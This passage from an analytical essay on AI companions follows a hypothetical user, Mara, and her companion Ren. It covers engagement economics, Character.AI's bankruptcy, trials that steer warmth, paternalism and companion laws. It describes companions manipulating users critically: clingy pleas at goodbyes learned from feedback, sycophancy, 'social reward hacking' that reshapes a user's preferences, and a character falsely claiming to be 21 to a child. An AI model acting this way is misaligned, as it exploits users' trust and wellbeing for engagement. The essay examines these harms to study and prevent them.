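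The last row of the table matters most to Mara, who wants more human friends. If Ren helped Mara and users like her find friends, and those users left after five months on average, each would be worth only $50. Recommendations could make up the difference. If half of the customers who left each brought in one new customer, and the new customers did the same, each original customer would be worth $100. Some therapists and driving instructors presumably rely on recommendations in this way. Companion users may be less inclined to recommend the product, because many people would rather not explain why they needed it.

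This assumes that the provider can wait. With retention at 0.85, pressuring users brings in more money in total than plain conduct over the first nine months, but less from the tenth month on. A company that has to show results this quarter, or that may run out of cash within a few months, would earn more by pressuring its users, even if everyone there understood the formula.

### How an agent can learn to plead without instructions

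Even managers who care about long-term results may end up with an agent that pursues short-term ones if they train it on users' immediate reactions, such as a thumbs-up or another message.

Suppose a companion answers 1% of farewells with a teasing line because people sometimes talk that way in the text it learned from. Those lines get more messages back, so they score higher in training. If each round of training doubles the odds of a teasing reply, the companion will tease in about 56% of farewells after seven rounds, even though nobody asked for this and possibly nobody noticed.

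De Freitas and colleagues mention a related behavior, sycophancy, in which chatbots flatter people or echo their opinions, and attribute it to training on users' preferences. They don't claim to know where the farewells in their audit came from. Possible sources include training and instructions from developers. The numbers above therefore show how training could produce clingy goodbyes, but not that it did so in these apps.

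The timing of feedback makes the problem worse. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds, but a cancellation may come months and thousands of replies later, when it is very hard to tell which reply caused it. The company may never learn that Mara has made two friends at work. Managers who want customers to be content in three years may still train the agent on what they can measure now. Users the agent has driven away also stop giving feedback, so later rounds of training rely on those who didn't mind its behavior.

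A provider could train on renewals instead. That should remove pleas that cost it customers, but it would favour anything that keeps people paying, including dependence. Or it could build some limits into the product and accept the loss of income.

Liesl Yearsley founded Cognea, whose platform other firms used to build conversational agents, and ran it from 2007 to 2014. In MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, she recalls that her company could double sales, or raise use from a few seconds to an hour or more a day. This troubled her, so the company built in rules meant to steer users in a positive direction. She gives no data, and as a founder she has some reason to make her company's agents sound powerful. She also thinks the big technology companies "do not have bad intentions", but that financial markets may push them towards addictive products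 anyway. That argument doesn't depend on her figures. A company that adopts rules like Cognea's may lose ground to its competitors.

### When the provider changes

The hopeful argument also depends on the provider staying in business and keeping the same goals. Character.AI, which investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running and would otherwise shut it down.

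Character.ai's bankruptcy is weak evidence that treating customers badly is unprofitable. Families had sued the company over harm to their children, and its legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems. Millions of users were still coming back every month, so the punishment came from lawsuits rather than from customers noticing bad treatment and leaving.

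The company's incentives had changed well before the bankruptcy. Someone who joined in 2024 joined an app funded mainly by subscriptions. The company introduced advertising in mid-2025, and by August 2026 its monthly advertising income had grown fivefold to nearly half of its revenue. Advertising gave the company a new reason to keep people talking, though the characters may have talked exactly as before.

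Then the company looked for a new owner. On November 14 it picked an initial bidder called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bidder had been incorporated only the day before. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy. Users trying to find out whose goals their companions would serve next could learn little more than the name of a shell company.

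Character.AI's $10 million sale contract covered the app, the models, the brand and the users' chats. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the company's promises in the contract about users' consent and privacy would lapse as soon as the sale closed. The contract also required a court order allowing the chats to move without anyone's further consent.

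Character.AI users had reason to expect their chats to stay private. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports on a Justice Department filing that quotes a Character.AI chatbot assuring users that it wouldn't share their conversations "unless you give the okay". However, the privacy policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if the business was sold, and the company had updated that policy in July, while it was already looking for a buyer. The chatbot presumably said what a trustworthy friend would say, but it had no control over the records, so it couldn't guarantee what would happen to them.

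A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale, which involved more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Oregon's attorney general also secured a court-appointed monitor to review what would happen to the data (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*). The terms have since improved. On December 2, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, and that the sale would exclude minors' accounts and data (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Adults' information will go to the buyer with the platform. The court still has to approve the deal, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

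Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says it is transferring the records so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Many users probably want that, since a companion that had forgotten them would hardly be the same. The company also says the buyer is committed to high privacy and safety standards, but this is reassuring only if the buyer can afford to meet them. The price was about six months of Character.AI's revenue, and the business was spending more than twice what it earned, so the new owner will have to earn more from these users or spend less on them.

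If Ren's provider were sold in this way, Mara might not notice. Ren would greet her by name the next evening and ask about the same colleagues, but her fee would go to a company she had never heard of. She could delete her account before the sale, as Character.AI's users can, but then she would lose Ren.

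## Who should decide what is good for the user in the long run?

Suppose a charity bought Ren and told its engineers to serve only Mara. Most conflicts of interest would disappear, but what Mara wants tonight would still sometimes conflict with what she wants in the long run. For example, she would like to keep talking tonight, but over the years she wants more human friends and probably more sleep. Even a perfectly loyal agent would have to choose when it couldn't give her both.

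Two large trials suggest that how much people enjoy a companion is a poor indicator of whether it leaves them better off. If the companions people enjoy most also left them better off, the question of who should decide what is good for them would rarely come up.

### A dial for warmth

Kirk and colleagues ran the trials with 3,534 UK adults. In one trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to it once and answered more questions roughly a month later.

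The researchers used a number, λ, to set how strongly the model sought a relationship. Partway through its calculations, a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers took about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply was friendly and confiding and the other distant, and learned from them a direction *v* that separates the two styles. They then replaced each list *h* with

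h + λv

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it strongly seeks a relationship, and at −1 it avoids one. Each person got one of five settings in this range. A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can override such instructions during a conversation. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner halfway through, models with written instructions mostly complied, while strongly steered ones hardly changed.

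The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their own emotional lives or UK policy, and gave half of the models a memory of earlier conversations.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between *liking* an experience (getting pleasure from it) and *wanting* it (being driven to seek it again). The two usually go together, but in addiction a person can keep seeking something they enjoy less and less.

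Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the model was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, meaning how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. The table compares versions with λ above zero ("warm") to versions with λ below zero ("cool").

| Outcome | Warm versions' lead over cool ones |
| --- | --- |
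| Engaging, first session | 11 points out of 100 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | 4 points |
| Helpful, whole month | 0.2 points (not significant) |
| Separation distress | 6.0 points |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after the month | 0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

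The warm versions were more engaging than the cool ones at first, but they lost most of that lead within twenty sessions. About half of the change came from people getting used to the warm versions, and the rest came from people growing fonder of the cool ones. An agent that seems dull on the first day may therefore seem less dull a month later.

Meanwhile, separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People can be sad when a good holiday ends without being addicted to it. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that attachment can also grow in healthy human relationships while the excitement fades. They worry because people also came to feel less understood and connected. This decline was faster with the warm versions, although they continued to score higher.

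People can misreport their feelings, so the researchers also measured behaviour. At the end of the month, they told participants the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing, but 44% did it. The odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two trials. The moderately warm version got the most goodbyes, but the coldest also got a fair number, so there was no significant difference between warm and cool versions overall. Saying goodbye to the coldest version left 15.8% of people feeling worse about it, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others.

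Participants varied widely around these averages. For 45% of them, liking and wanting rose together, and for 18% both fell. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency forming. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cool one, one more person fitted this pattern. The figure was one more in every 11 when they compared warm versions discussing emotions with cool ones discussing politics. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the method counts only the direction of each person's trend, so a tiny drop in liking and a tiny rise in wanting are enough to put someone in this group.

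### Four weeks without a benefit

People felt a little more cheerful after talking to a warm version than to a cool one, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, the warm versions had made no discernible difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection or general well-being. For emotional health, the margin of error was only 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a large average benefit is very unlikely.

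People who talked to the AI about their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). The emotional conversations may not have hurt them, though. Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same, so the emotional group may simply have missed out on an improvement. This comparison isn't randomised either.

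The null result can't show whether people would have been better off with no AI at all, because the randomised comparison was between a warm AI and a cool one. The participants were also paid volunteers who chose topics from a menu, and only a third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. Mara, by contrast, chose Ren, has months of history with it, and talks to it late at night. The study also used a much smaller model than the leading ones and lasted only four weeks.

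There is another difficulty with the dial itself. Turning it up made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. On tests of sycophancy, scores rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used. Some of the effects may therefore come from flattery. (The trials also included weekly persuasion tasks, one of them about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues plan to publish those results separately, and they could show whether a warmer AI is also more persuasive.)

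The results still matter for commercial products, because developers could end up near the setting that creates the most attachment without trying to. Attachment and appeal peaked at a moderate setting of about 0.5, while the warmest setting put people off. The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking each year, with the median 2025 model at about 0.3. Developers often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, which is when warmth has its largest advantage.

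### Companions that do help

Other trials have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a six-week study of college students in which a wellness-oriented companion improved emotional and general well-being, compared with students who didn't get the app. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports that clinically oriented chatbots have reduced depression and distress, though their long-term effects remain uncertain.

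These findings are compatible with the null result. The student study compared having an app built to help people with having no app, whereas Kirk and colleagues compared different degrees of warmth. Perhaps a companion helps through what it gets people to think about or do, and warmth mostly adds attachment. This fits the case of Laura, the on-screen exercise adviser, whose friendliness strengthened the bond without making people exercise more. If this is right, a loyal provider should judge Ren by how the rest of Mara's life is going, and shouldn't take her fondness for Ren as evidence that Ren is helping her.

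### What a companion should aim at

In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) ask what makes relationships between people appropriate and apply the answer to AI assistants. They conclude that a relationship should usually benefit the person, leave her room to flourish, respect her autonomy, and show care for her needs. They intend these four values as a minimum, so that people remain free to decide what kind of relationship with an AI they want, if any.

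Manzini and colleagues' distinction between benefit and flourishing is the most useful one for Mara. Benefit covers particular, mostly short-term effects, such as feeling better after a chat. Flourishing is about whether she is becoming the kind of person she wants to be. A companion that always agrees with her might benefit her but hinder her flourishing, because she would have fewer occasions to notice that she was wrong. She might also come to expect the same agreement from people. Manzini and colleagues don't think everyone has to use a companion for self-improvement, but they worry that companies will build only the agreeable kind, and that people who want one that sometimes disagrees won't find it.

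On their account, care is mainly the developer's duty. They imagine a visually impaired person who doesn't register for an assistance programme because her AI already helps her get around the city. If the developer then drops the product, she loses that help and isn't registered for the programme either. A developer that lets people rely on its product this way should plan for what happens to them if the service ends.

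Three of the same researchers also worked on *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, which repeats the four values and makes two of them more concrete. Respecting autonomy includes letting users control how deep and intense the relationship gets. Supporting flourishing means an agent should complement human relationships rather than replace them. By that standard, Ren might help Mara work out what to say to a colleague she'd like to know better, and then respond encouragingly when she says she was out on Friday.

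Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, approach the problem from the other end, by listing what can go wrong. They discuss eighteen traits, four of them in detail:

- **No natural endpoint.** The companion can go on forever, so the user has to end the relationship and may feel guilty about it. One Replika user stopped chatting for a day while he worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it.
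- **Vulnerability to shutdown.** The company can discontinue the companion or change it beyond recognition.
- **High attachment anxiety.** The companion is needy or jealous, and discourages the user from seeing other people.
- **A tendency to make people protective.** It seems fragile or afraid, so people spend care on it that they might have given to someone who needed it.

Most of the design advice from Knox and colleagues follows from the list. They recommend that companions respond supportively when users are busy, welcome news of other friends, and say things like "I don't experience distress when offline." They also recommend that companies publish a shutdown plan at launch and watch for signs that users are withdrawing from other people. They describe their causal claims as hypotheses for others to test, but cite the audit of farewells on companion apps as an example of companions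 already behaving needily.

Their most interesting suggestion is that companions should be able to leave. Some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s and 2000s, grow up, find a partner and move out, which gives the owner a happy ending. Ren could similarly become more independent as Mara made friends, and eventually leave to do something else. That might well hurt Mara less than a cancellation. But the departure would also be fictional, so people who object to simulated friendship would have to decide whether they object to a fiction meant to make the user less dependent. A provider that depends on renewals would also have little reason to include such an ending.

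### A companion that changes its own judge

All these proposals depend on some idea of what is good for Mara. Asking her is the natural way to find out, but her answer may depend on how long she has been talking to Ren.

Developers usually assume that a person has certain goals, that the AI learns them, and that the person's feedback shows how well it is doing. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a close relationship with an AI changes both the goals and the feedback. The paper uses *socioaffective alignment* to mean aligning an AI with a person while accounting for how they influence each other. One possible failure is *social reward hacking*, in which an AI uses social cues to shape what someone wants or perceives, and so scores well in the short term at the expense of that person's well-being. The paper compares this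 to a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up, since a companion could similarly get better ratings by making its user easier to please.

Suppose Mara scores two ways of spending an evening out of ten (the numbers are invented):

| | With Ren | With colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In her first week | 5 | 7 |
| After a year of evenings with Ren | 8 | 4 |

Her first-week scores imply that a year of evenings with Ren was a mistake, but her later scores imply that it was an excellent choice. If the provider surveys her at the end of the year, it will correctly find that she is satisfied.

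Some evidence suggests that preferences do move in this direction. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the 28-day study with OpenAI mentioned earlier. When people talked to ChatGPT about personal matters for five minutes a day, their preference for discussing such things with a human fell by 10.3%, and their preference for discussing them with an AI rose by 11.6%. Open-ended conversations had somewhat smaller effects, and impersonal ones had almost none. Nobody had instructed the model to be supportive. These are stated preferences, however, and people may not act on them.

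Shi and colleagues want AI systems to encourage users to also discuss their worries with a friend, a relative or a professional. That seems sensible and easy to do. They also want to limit what systems remember from emotional conversations, because they argue that memory speeds up attachment. The case for this limit is weaker, since memory had little effect on most outcomes in the trials with the dial, even though people noticed it.

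Preferences can change without being corrupted. Perhaps Mara's colleagues are dull and it took her a year to admit it. People's tastes also change when they move to a new city or have a child, and few would say that their old tastes should still guide their choices. The essay on socioaffective alignment concedes that it is hard to tell a legitimate change of preference from undue influence. This makes it hard to say whether Ren should be judged by the standards of the earlier Mara, the present Mara, or someone else.

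### Four standards

The easiest standard to apply is **what Mara wants now**. Following it respects her, and she knows things that Ren doesn't, such as how badly she needs to talk tonight. But if Ren follows it every night, she may never get the evenings with friends that she also wants, because no single evening with Ren ever seems like the one to give up. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. In the trials, what people wanted at first also overstated how much they would enjoy a warm agent a month later.

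Ren could instead go by **Mara's considered wishes**, the ones she would have if she were fully informed and had time to think clearly. Manzini and colleagues call these ideal preferences, and note that developers usually rely on the preferences people reveal through clicks and ratings because those are easier to measure. On a quiet Sunday, Mara might say that friends matter more to her than anything else, and Ren could act on that on Friday night. But she may only have been repeating her mother's idea of a healthy life. She also thinks much of this through with Ren, which can bring up some facts and leave out others. And she can't be fully informed about a year with Ren until she has lived through it, and by then it may have changed her.

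Ren could instead be guided by **her later approval**, doing whatever she will be glad of in five years. This standard can justify some useful discomfort, since she might be grateful that Ren talked her into joining a choir she hated at first. But it fails in the case shown in the table above, where Ren has helped to shape the person whose approval counts. It also seems to permit almost any amount of pressure that works. And people can be content with something that did them no measurable good. In the four-week trials, 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study, although the warm versions had done nothing for their health. Enjoying a paid study isn't the same as endorsing a companion, but a provider could easily mistake one for the other.

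The remaining standard is **an objective account of welfare**, on which some things are good for Mara whether or not she wants them. Philosophers often include health, knowledge and close relationships. Kirk and colleagues' essay draws on a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and relatedness, or roughly, to be good at things, to make their own choices and to belong. A major advantage of this standard is that Ren can't meet it by changing Mara's mind. If she has stopped seeing people, she is worse off by this standard even if she says she is happy.

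But a list of goods can fit a particular person badly. Suppose Mara has two close friends and is happy spending her evenings on a novel, but Ren counts her social contacts and keeps suggesting the pub. Or the easiest contact for Ren to encourage may be a brother who belittles her. Someone also has to write the list. Manzini and colleagues admit that their values come from Western philosophy, and Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combodied Agents* that a few institutions build and align general-purpose models for people with very different ideas of a good life.

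The standards fail in different circumstances, so agreement between them is some evidence of what is good for the user. On an ordinary night before an early start, Mara would probably be glad to have slept, whether she was asked on Sunday or in five years, and any list of human goods would probably include sleep, so Ren has good grounds to mention the time. The standards conflict over whether she should spend her Fridays with Ren or with colleagues. Here Ren can remind her that she once said she wanted more friends and ask if she still does. A provider that finds its users delighted but increasingly isolated has a reason to investigate and to tell them what it found, but not yet a reason to overrule them.

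### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good without her agreement. Mara is an adult, and people may say that if she wants to spend her evenings talking to software, nobody has the standing to call those evenings wasted, least of all the software's maker. A charity might be more paternalistic than a company, because it would be so sure it was helping. Manzini and colleagues share some of this worry and warn against assistants that make decisions contrary to a user's own idea of her interests.

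One reply is that no setting of the dial is neutral. The provider has to give Ren some degree of warmth, and leaving λ at zero only passes the choice to whoever trained the model. A provider that picks a warm setting because new users like it influences people's lives as much as one that picks a cooler setting because it is less likely to make them dependent. This is convincing for defaults, but it wouldn't entitle the provider to turn the warmth back down after Mara had turned it up.

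Another reply is that Ren would only be holding Mara to her own goals. That works well if she has asked for it in advance, but less well if Ren has to guess. Ding and colleagues describe an older person who misses a dose of medicine. An agent can send another reminder, and a robot can bring the pills, but neither response makes sense until someone knows why the person missed the dose. She may have forgotten, be confused, have side effects, or have decided not to take it. Similarly, when Mara is still talking at half past eleven, she may have lost track of time or had awful news, and Ren can ask which it is. Asking takes a few seconds and leaves the decision with Mara, so it is hard to see as paternalism unless Ren keeps asking.

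Defenders can also point out that friends often tell each other to go to bed, to leave the boyfriend or to see a doctor. But a friend is one voice among several, and has something to lose by being overbearing. Manzini and colleagues note that an AI is invulnerable to the sanctions people ordinarily use on each other, such as anger, disappointment or a loss of respect. A provider can also have its AI nag a million people in the same way at once. So there is a good case for letting Ren apply less pressure than a friend may, even when its advice is just as good.

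The charge of paternalism is weakest when someone can't judge for herself or the damage would be permanent. Few people would object if a companion intervened to protect a child, or got a human involved when a user was in danger of harming herself. Ding and colleagues suggest matching the intervention to the risk and to how easily someone can reverse it. The harm from a late night is easy to reverse. A gradual loss of friends is harder to assess, because each evening does little harm but the total may be serious. No single evening would justify Ren in refusing to talk, so this case calls more for better information than for stronger pressure.

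The decision should be Mara's, and the provider's job is to help her make it well. It could tell her what trials have found about people in her position and ask her every few months what she wants from Ren. Since people in the trials overrated warmth at first and grew to like a reserved agent, the provider could also have her try a warm and a reserved version of Ren for several weeks each before she chooses a permanent setting.

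Mara might do all this and still choose the warmest version of Ren and the latest nights. Ren may have shaped what she wants by then, and a critic could say that the choice isn't really hers. But jobs, marriages and old friends shape what people want too. To justify overruling her, the critic would have to show that Ren had changed her in a way she would object to if she understood it. The first step would be to explain the change to her and see whether she objects.

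## Can disclosure and law settle whose agent it is?

Mara can't object to a change that nobody has explained to her, so it matters what the provider must tell her. At present, the law mostly requires providers to tell users that a companion is an AI, which Mara already knows.

A provider could also tell her whom Ren serves, for instance by saying that the company writes Ren's instructions and collects the fee. Or it could tell her when someone has paid for a recommendation, such as the restaurant Ren suggests for dinner. Labeling Ren as an AI discloses neither of these facts, and disclosing that the company instructs Ren doesn't tell her whether the restaurant pays to be mentioned.

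Here is roughly what each disclosure would do for people who hold each of the four views:

| View | "Ren is an AI" | "Ren's maker instructs it and collects the fee" | "Someone paid for this recommendation" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The friendship is a deception | Prevents the crudest deception, which Mara wasn't under | Corrects the belief that Ren's opinion of the renewal is its own | Makes one message honest, but the care is still simulated |
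| The wrong lies in manipulation | Doesn't change the plea | Exposes some hidden influence, but doesn't relieve pressure she can already see | Fixes a hidden advertisement, but not a guilt trip |
| Influence is fine if it helps and she accepts it | Necessary for consent | Necessary for consent, and probably what she most needs to know | Necessary for consent to that purchase |
| The agent owes her loyalty | Beside the point | Reveals the conflict of interest without removing it | Reveals one more conflict |

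Notices alone could satisfy only people who rely on consent, and even they would want Mara to be free to leave. People who demand loyalty would want more than notices, because a client whose lawyer admits to being paid by the other side still needs a different lawyer. Clients can agree to some conflicts of interest once they are fully informed, but a line in the terms of service would hardly inform them. Notices may also have little effect. In the e-book experiment described earlier, "Sponsored" labels made no clear difference to what people chose.

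### Noticing that an agent works for someone else

Telling Mara whom Ren serves will help only if she can think of software as on someone's side. In *Perceptions of Agent Loyalty with Ancillary Users*, Reig, Carter and colleagues (2021) used a task much like an escape room to test whether people think of software this way.

Each of 48 participants played a spy searching an office for seven wooden tags that spelled out a password. The office also contained seven decoys, and removing too many of them would set off an alarm. The owner, A.D., was away, but an artificial assistant in the room offered hints through a small robot, a face on a tablet or a pair of speakers. A researcher behind a partition secretly operated the assistant. For half of the participants, five of the seven hints led to real tags and two to decoys. For the other half, it was the reverse.

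People who got mostly bad hints agreed more strongly that the assistant had betrayed them (4.71 against 3.29 on a seven-point scale) and that it was loyal to someone else (4.50 against 3.17). Whether it had a robot's body, a face or only a voice made no difference to these ratings. The researchers never told participants whose assistant it was, but all except six thought it belonged to the person who worked in the office.

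So people can see an agent as belonging to someone else. But 4.5 is only slight agreement, each version of the experiment had eight participants, and the researchers call the work exploratory. Three participants mentioned the programmer when asked about loyalty, and one of them gave arguably the most accurate answer, writing that machines "do as they are programmed to do."

People's behavior was less reassuring. Those given mostly bad hints still responded as if they meant to follow about five of the seven, compared with six in the other group. Eight of these 24 people wrote that the assistant had been trying to help. They had much better evidence than Mara will get about the renewal, because a spy who found a decoy knew at once that the hint was bad.

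The participants also seem to have inferred whose assistant it was from where they met it. By the same reasoning, Mara would probably conclude that Ren is hers, since it is on her phone and she may have named it. If so, a notice about whom Ren serves would have to overcome an impression that the whole product creates. This is a guess, since the absent owner in the experiment was a person, not a company, and no participant had known the assistant for more than twenty minutes.

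### When a companion says it is human

Some companions contradict even the simplest disclosure, that they are software. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes an exchange made public in a filing in Character.AI's bankruptcy. A character called Kai claimed to be 21 and told a researcher posing as a 12-year-old that "no one can see ..." By giving an age, Kai was in effect claiming to be a person. The claim about privacy was also false, since the exchange appeared in the filing.

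This single exchange comes from a test designed to find bad behaviour, so it can't show how often companions say such things. But it illustrates why a label may not be enough, since a notice at the top of the screen comes from the company, while the claim to be 21 comes from the character the child is talking to and perhaps trusts.

A ban on such claims would also affect fiction, which people use these apps to create. A pirate character who says he has been at sea for thirty years is also claiming to be human, but an adult who created him isn't deceived. Whether a character may claim to be human should probably depend on whether the user is sincerely asking. If Mara sincerely asked Ren whether it was a person, Ren shouldn't say yes, even in the middle of a story. A provider could require its characters to step out of the story for questions like that, though the model would sometimes misjudge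 which questions are sincere.

### Whether reminders help

Several laws require providers to repeat the notice during long conversations, presumably on the theory that people get attached because they forget what they are talking to. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt this and, in a journal commentary that Michigan State University (2026) summarises, urge researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence. Laestadius told The Independent that the evidence "does not currently support" the idea, though it may seem intuitive.

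They argue that many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and therefore won't judge them or spread gossip, so reminding them that they are talking to a machine might encourage them to confide more. It could also hurt people like those described in University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, who get real support from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't a person. The researchers warn that reminders could, in extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts. They think the risk depends on the subject of the conversation, according to University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, so a reminder that is harmless during a chat about recipes might be cruel when someone has just said she is lonely.

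This is a commentary, not an experiment, so it shows that the case for reminders is weak but doesn't show that reminders do harm. Interviews in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) give its argument some support. Users were deeply attached to chatbots but denied that the chatbots had human qualities such as sentience, so a reminder would have told them nothing new.

One experiment seems to point the other way. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that people confided more in a chatbot, and felt more supported, when they believed it was a person. Both findings can be true because this experiment compared people who had been misled with people who hadn't. It supports telling users the truth at the start, but it provides little evidence about how someone like Mara, who has known for months that the chatbot is an AI, responds to reading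 the same sentence again.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning existing users to get no reminder, a reminder that the companion isn't human, or a reminder that the company collecting the fee also decides how the companion behaves. They could then measure distress and dependence, and whether users still follow the companion's spending advice. The reminder about the company seems more promising for the renewal, because only that reminder gives Mara a reason to discount what Ren says.

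### What the laws require

Laws on companions can govern what the provider discloses, the methods its agent uses, the harm that results, or whose interests the agent must put first. The main examples mostly govern disclosure and harm:

| Law | Disclosure | Method | Harm | Loyalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 243 (in force) | Notice if users might think the chatbot is human | Hardly any rules | Protocol for suicide and self-harm | No |
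| California, Adam's Law (mostly from July 2027) | Repeated notices to children, labels on ads | Detailed list, for children | Risk assessments, time limits, audits | No |
| New York (in force) | Notice daily and every three hours | No rules | Protocol for suicide and self-harm | No |
| EU AI Act (both provisions in force) | Notice that the user is dealing with AI | Bans manipulative techniques | The ban applies only to significant harm | No |
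| China (December 2025 draft) | Notice at the start and in long sessions | Bars emotional manipulation | Human help in a crisis | No |

**California's SB 243**, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot broadly, as any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions for things like customer service bots. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think this likely includes some general assistants, so the law could apply to the man who tells ChatGPT about his divorce.

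California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires little disclosure to adults. An operator must say that its chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person would be misled, so Ren's provider could argue that nobody is misled about Ren and say nothing. The operator must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. For users it knows are minors, it must disclose that they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

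An earlier version of the bill would have required regular outside audits and curbed manipulative ways of maximising engagement, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted text includes neither rule.

**Adam's Law**, which Governor Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, brings some of this back for children. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text. Operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from:

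- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship"
- expressing romantic interest, or claiming a special understanding of the child
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering the child excessively

If Mara were 17, this list would cover Ren's plea almost word for word. It would probably not cover the selective remark about the yearly plan, which doesn't mention the relationship. By default, children's companions must also operate without memory of earlier conversations, send no push notifications, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

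Paid recommendations are a possible weak point. The rule against improper advertising in conversations doesn't apply to recommendations that the user explicitly asks for, which would be the most useful ones to a seller. Another provision requires a label on any advertising shown to a child, but a paid answer to a child's own question may not count as advertising.

Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap. It deletes the old rules for minors when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new ones don't begin until July 1. In between, California would apparently not require break reminders for anyone. The audits start even later, and companies with under $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from them until 2032. Character.AI, which was earning about $64 million a year at its August 2026 rate, would be below that threshold.

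**New York** requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, even if no one is fooled. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and every three hours if it continues (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). They must also have a protocol for self-harm (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mondaq, *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*). The law exempts systems used primarily for research or technical assistance (JD Supra, *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*), so it may not cover an assistant that someone gradually comes to confide in.

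These two provisions would not prohibit a New York version of Ren from telling Mara, on the night of the renewal, that it isn't human and then pleading with her to stay.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to treating manipulation as the wrong. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies whether the distortion is the aim or the effect, which should make it harder for a company to excuse a plea by saying an optimiser produced it, though the word "purposefully" leaves some room for argument. The article also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

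Both bans require significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, which none of the philosophical definitions of manipulation discussed earlier require. Losing one month's fee would hardly count as significant harm, so Ren's plea could be manipulative and still be legal. The bans would apply much more clearly to a companion that talked a lonely pensioner out of her savings.

The bans have applied since February 2025. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission said enforcement would begin on August 2, 2026, when the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI also took effect. The Act makes an exception where this is obvious, so Mara might not get a notice in Europe either.

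China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI and remind them after two hours of continuous use. It would also bar companions from obstructing users who want to leave, and bar providers from making it a design goal to replace human contact or induce dependence. A final version could differ, but a rule about design goals comes closer to requiring loyalty than anything in the American statutes, because it concerns what the company is trying to achieve. It still wouldn't make the agent put its user first. The draft also requires services to follow the state's rules on content, so a companion would have to answer to the state as well.

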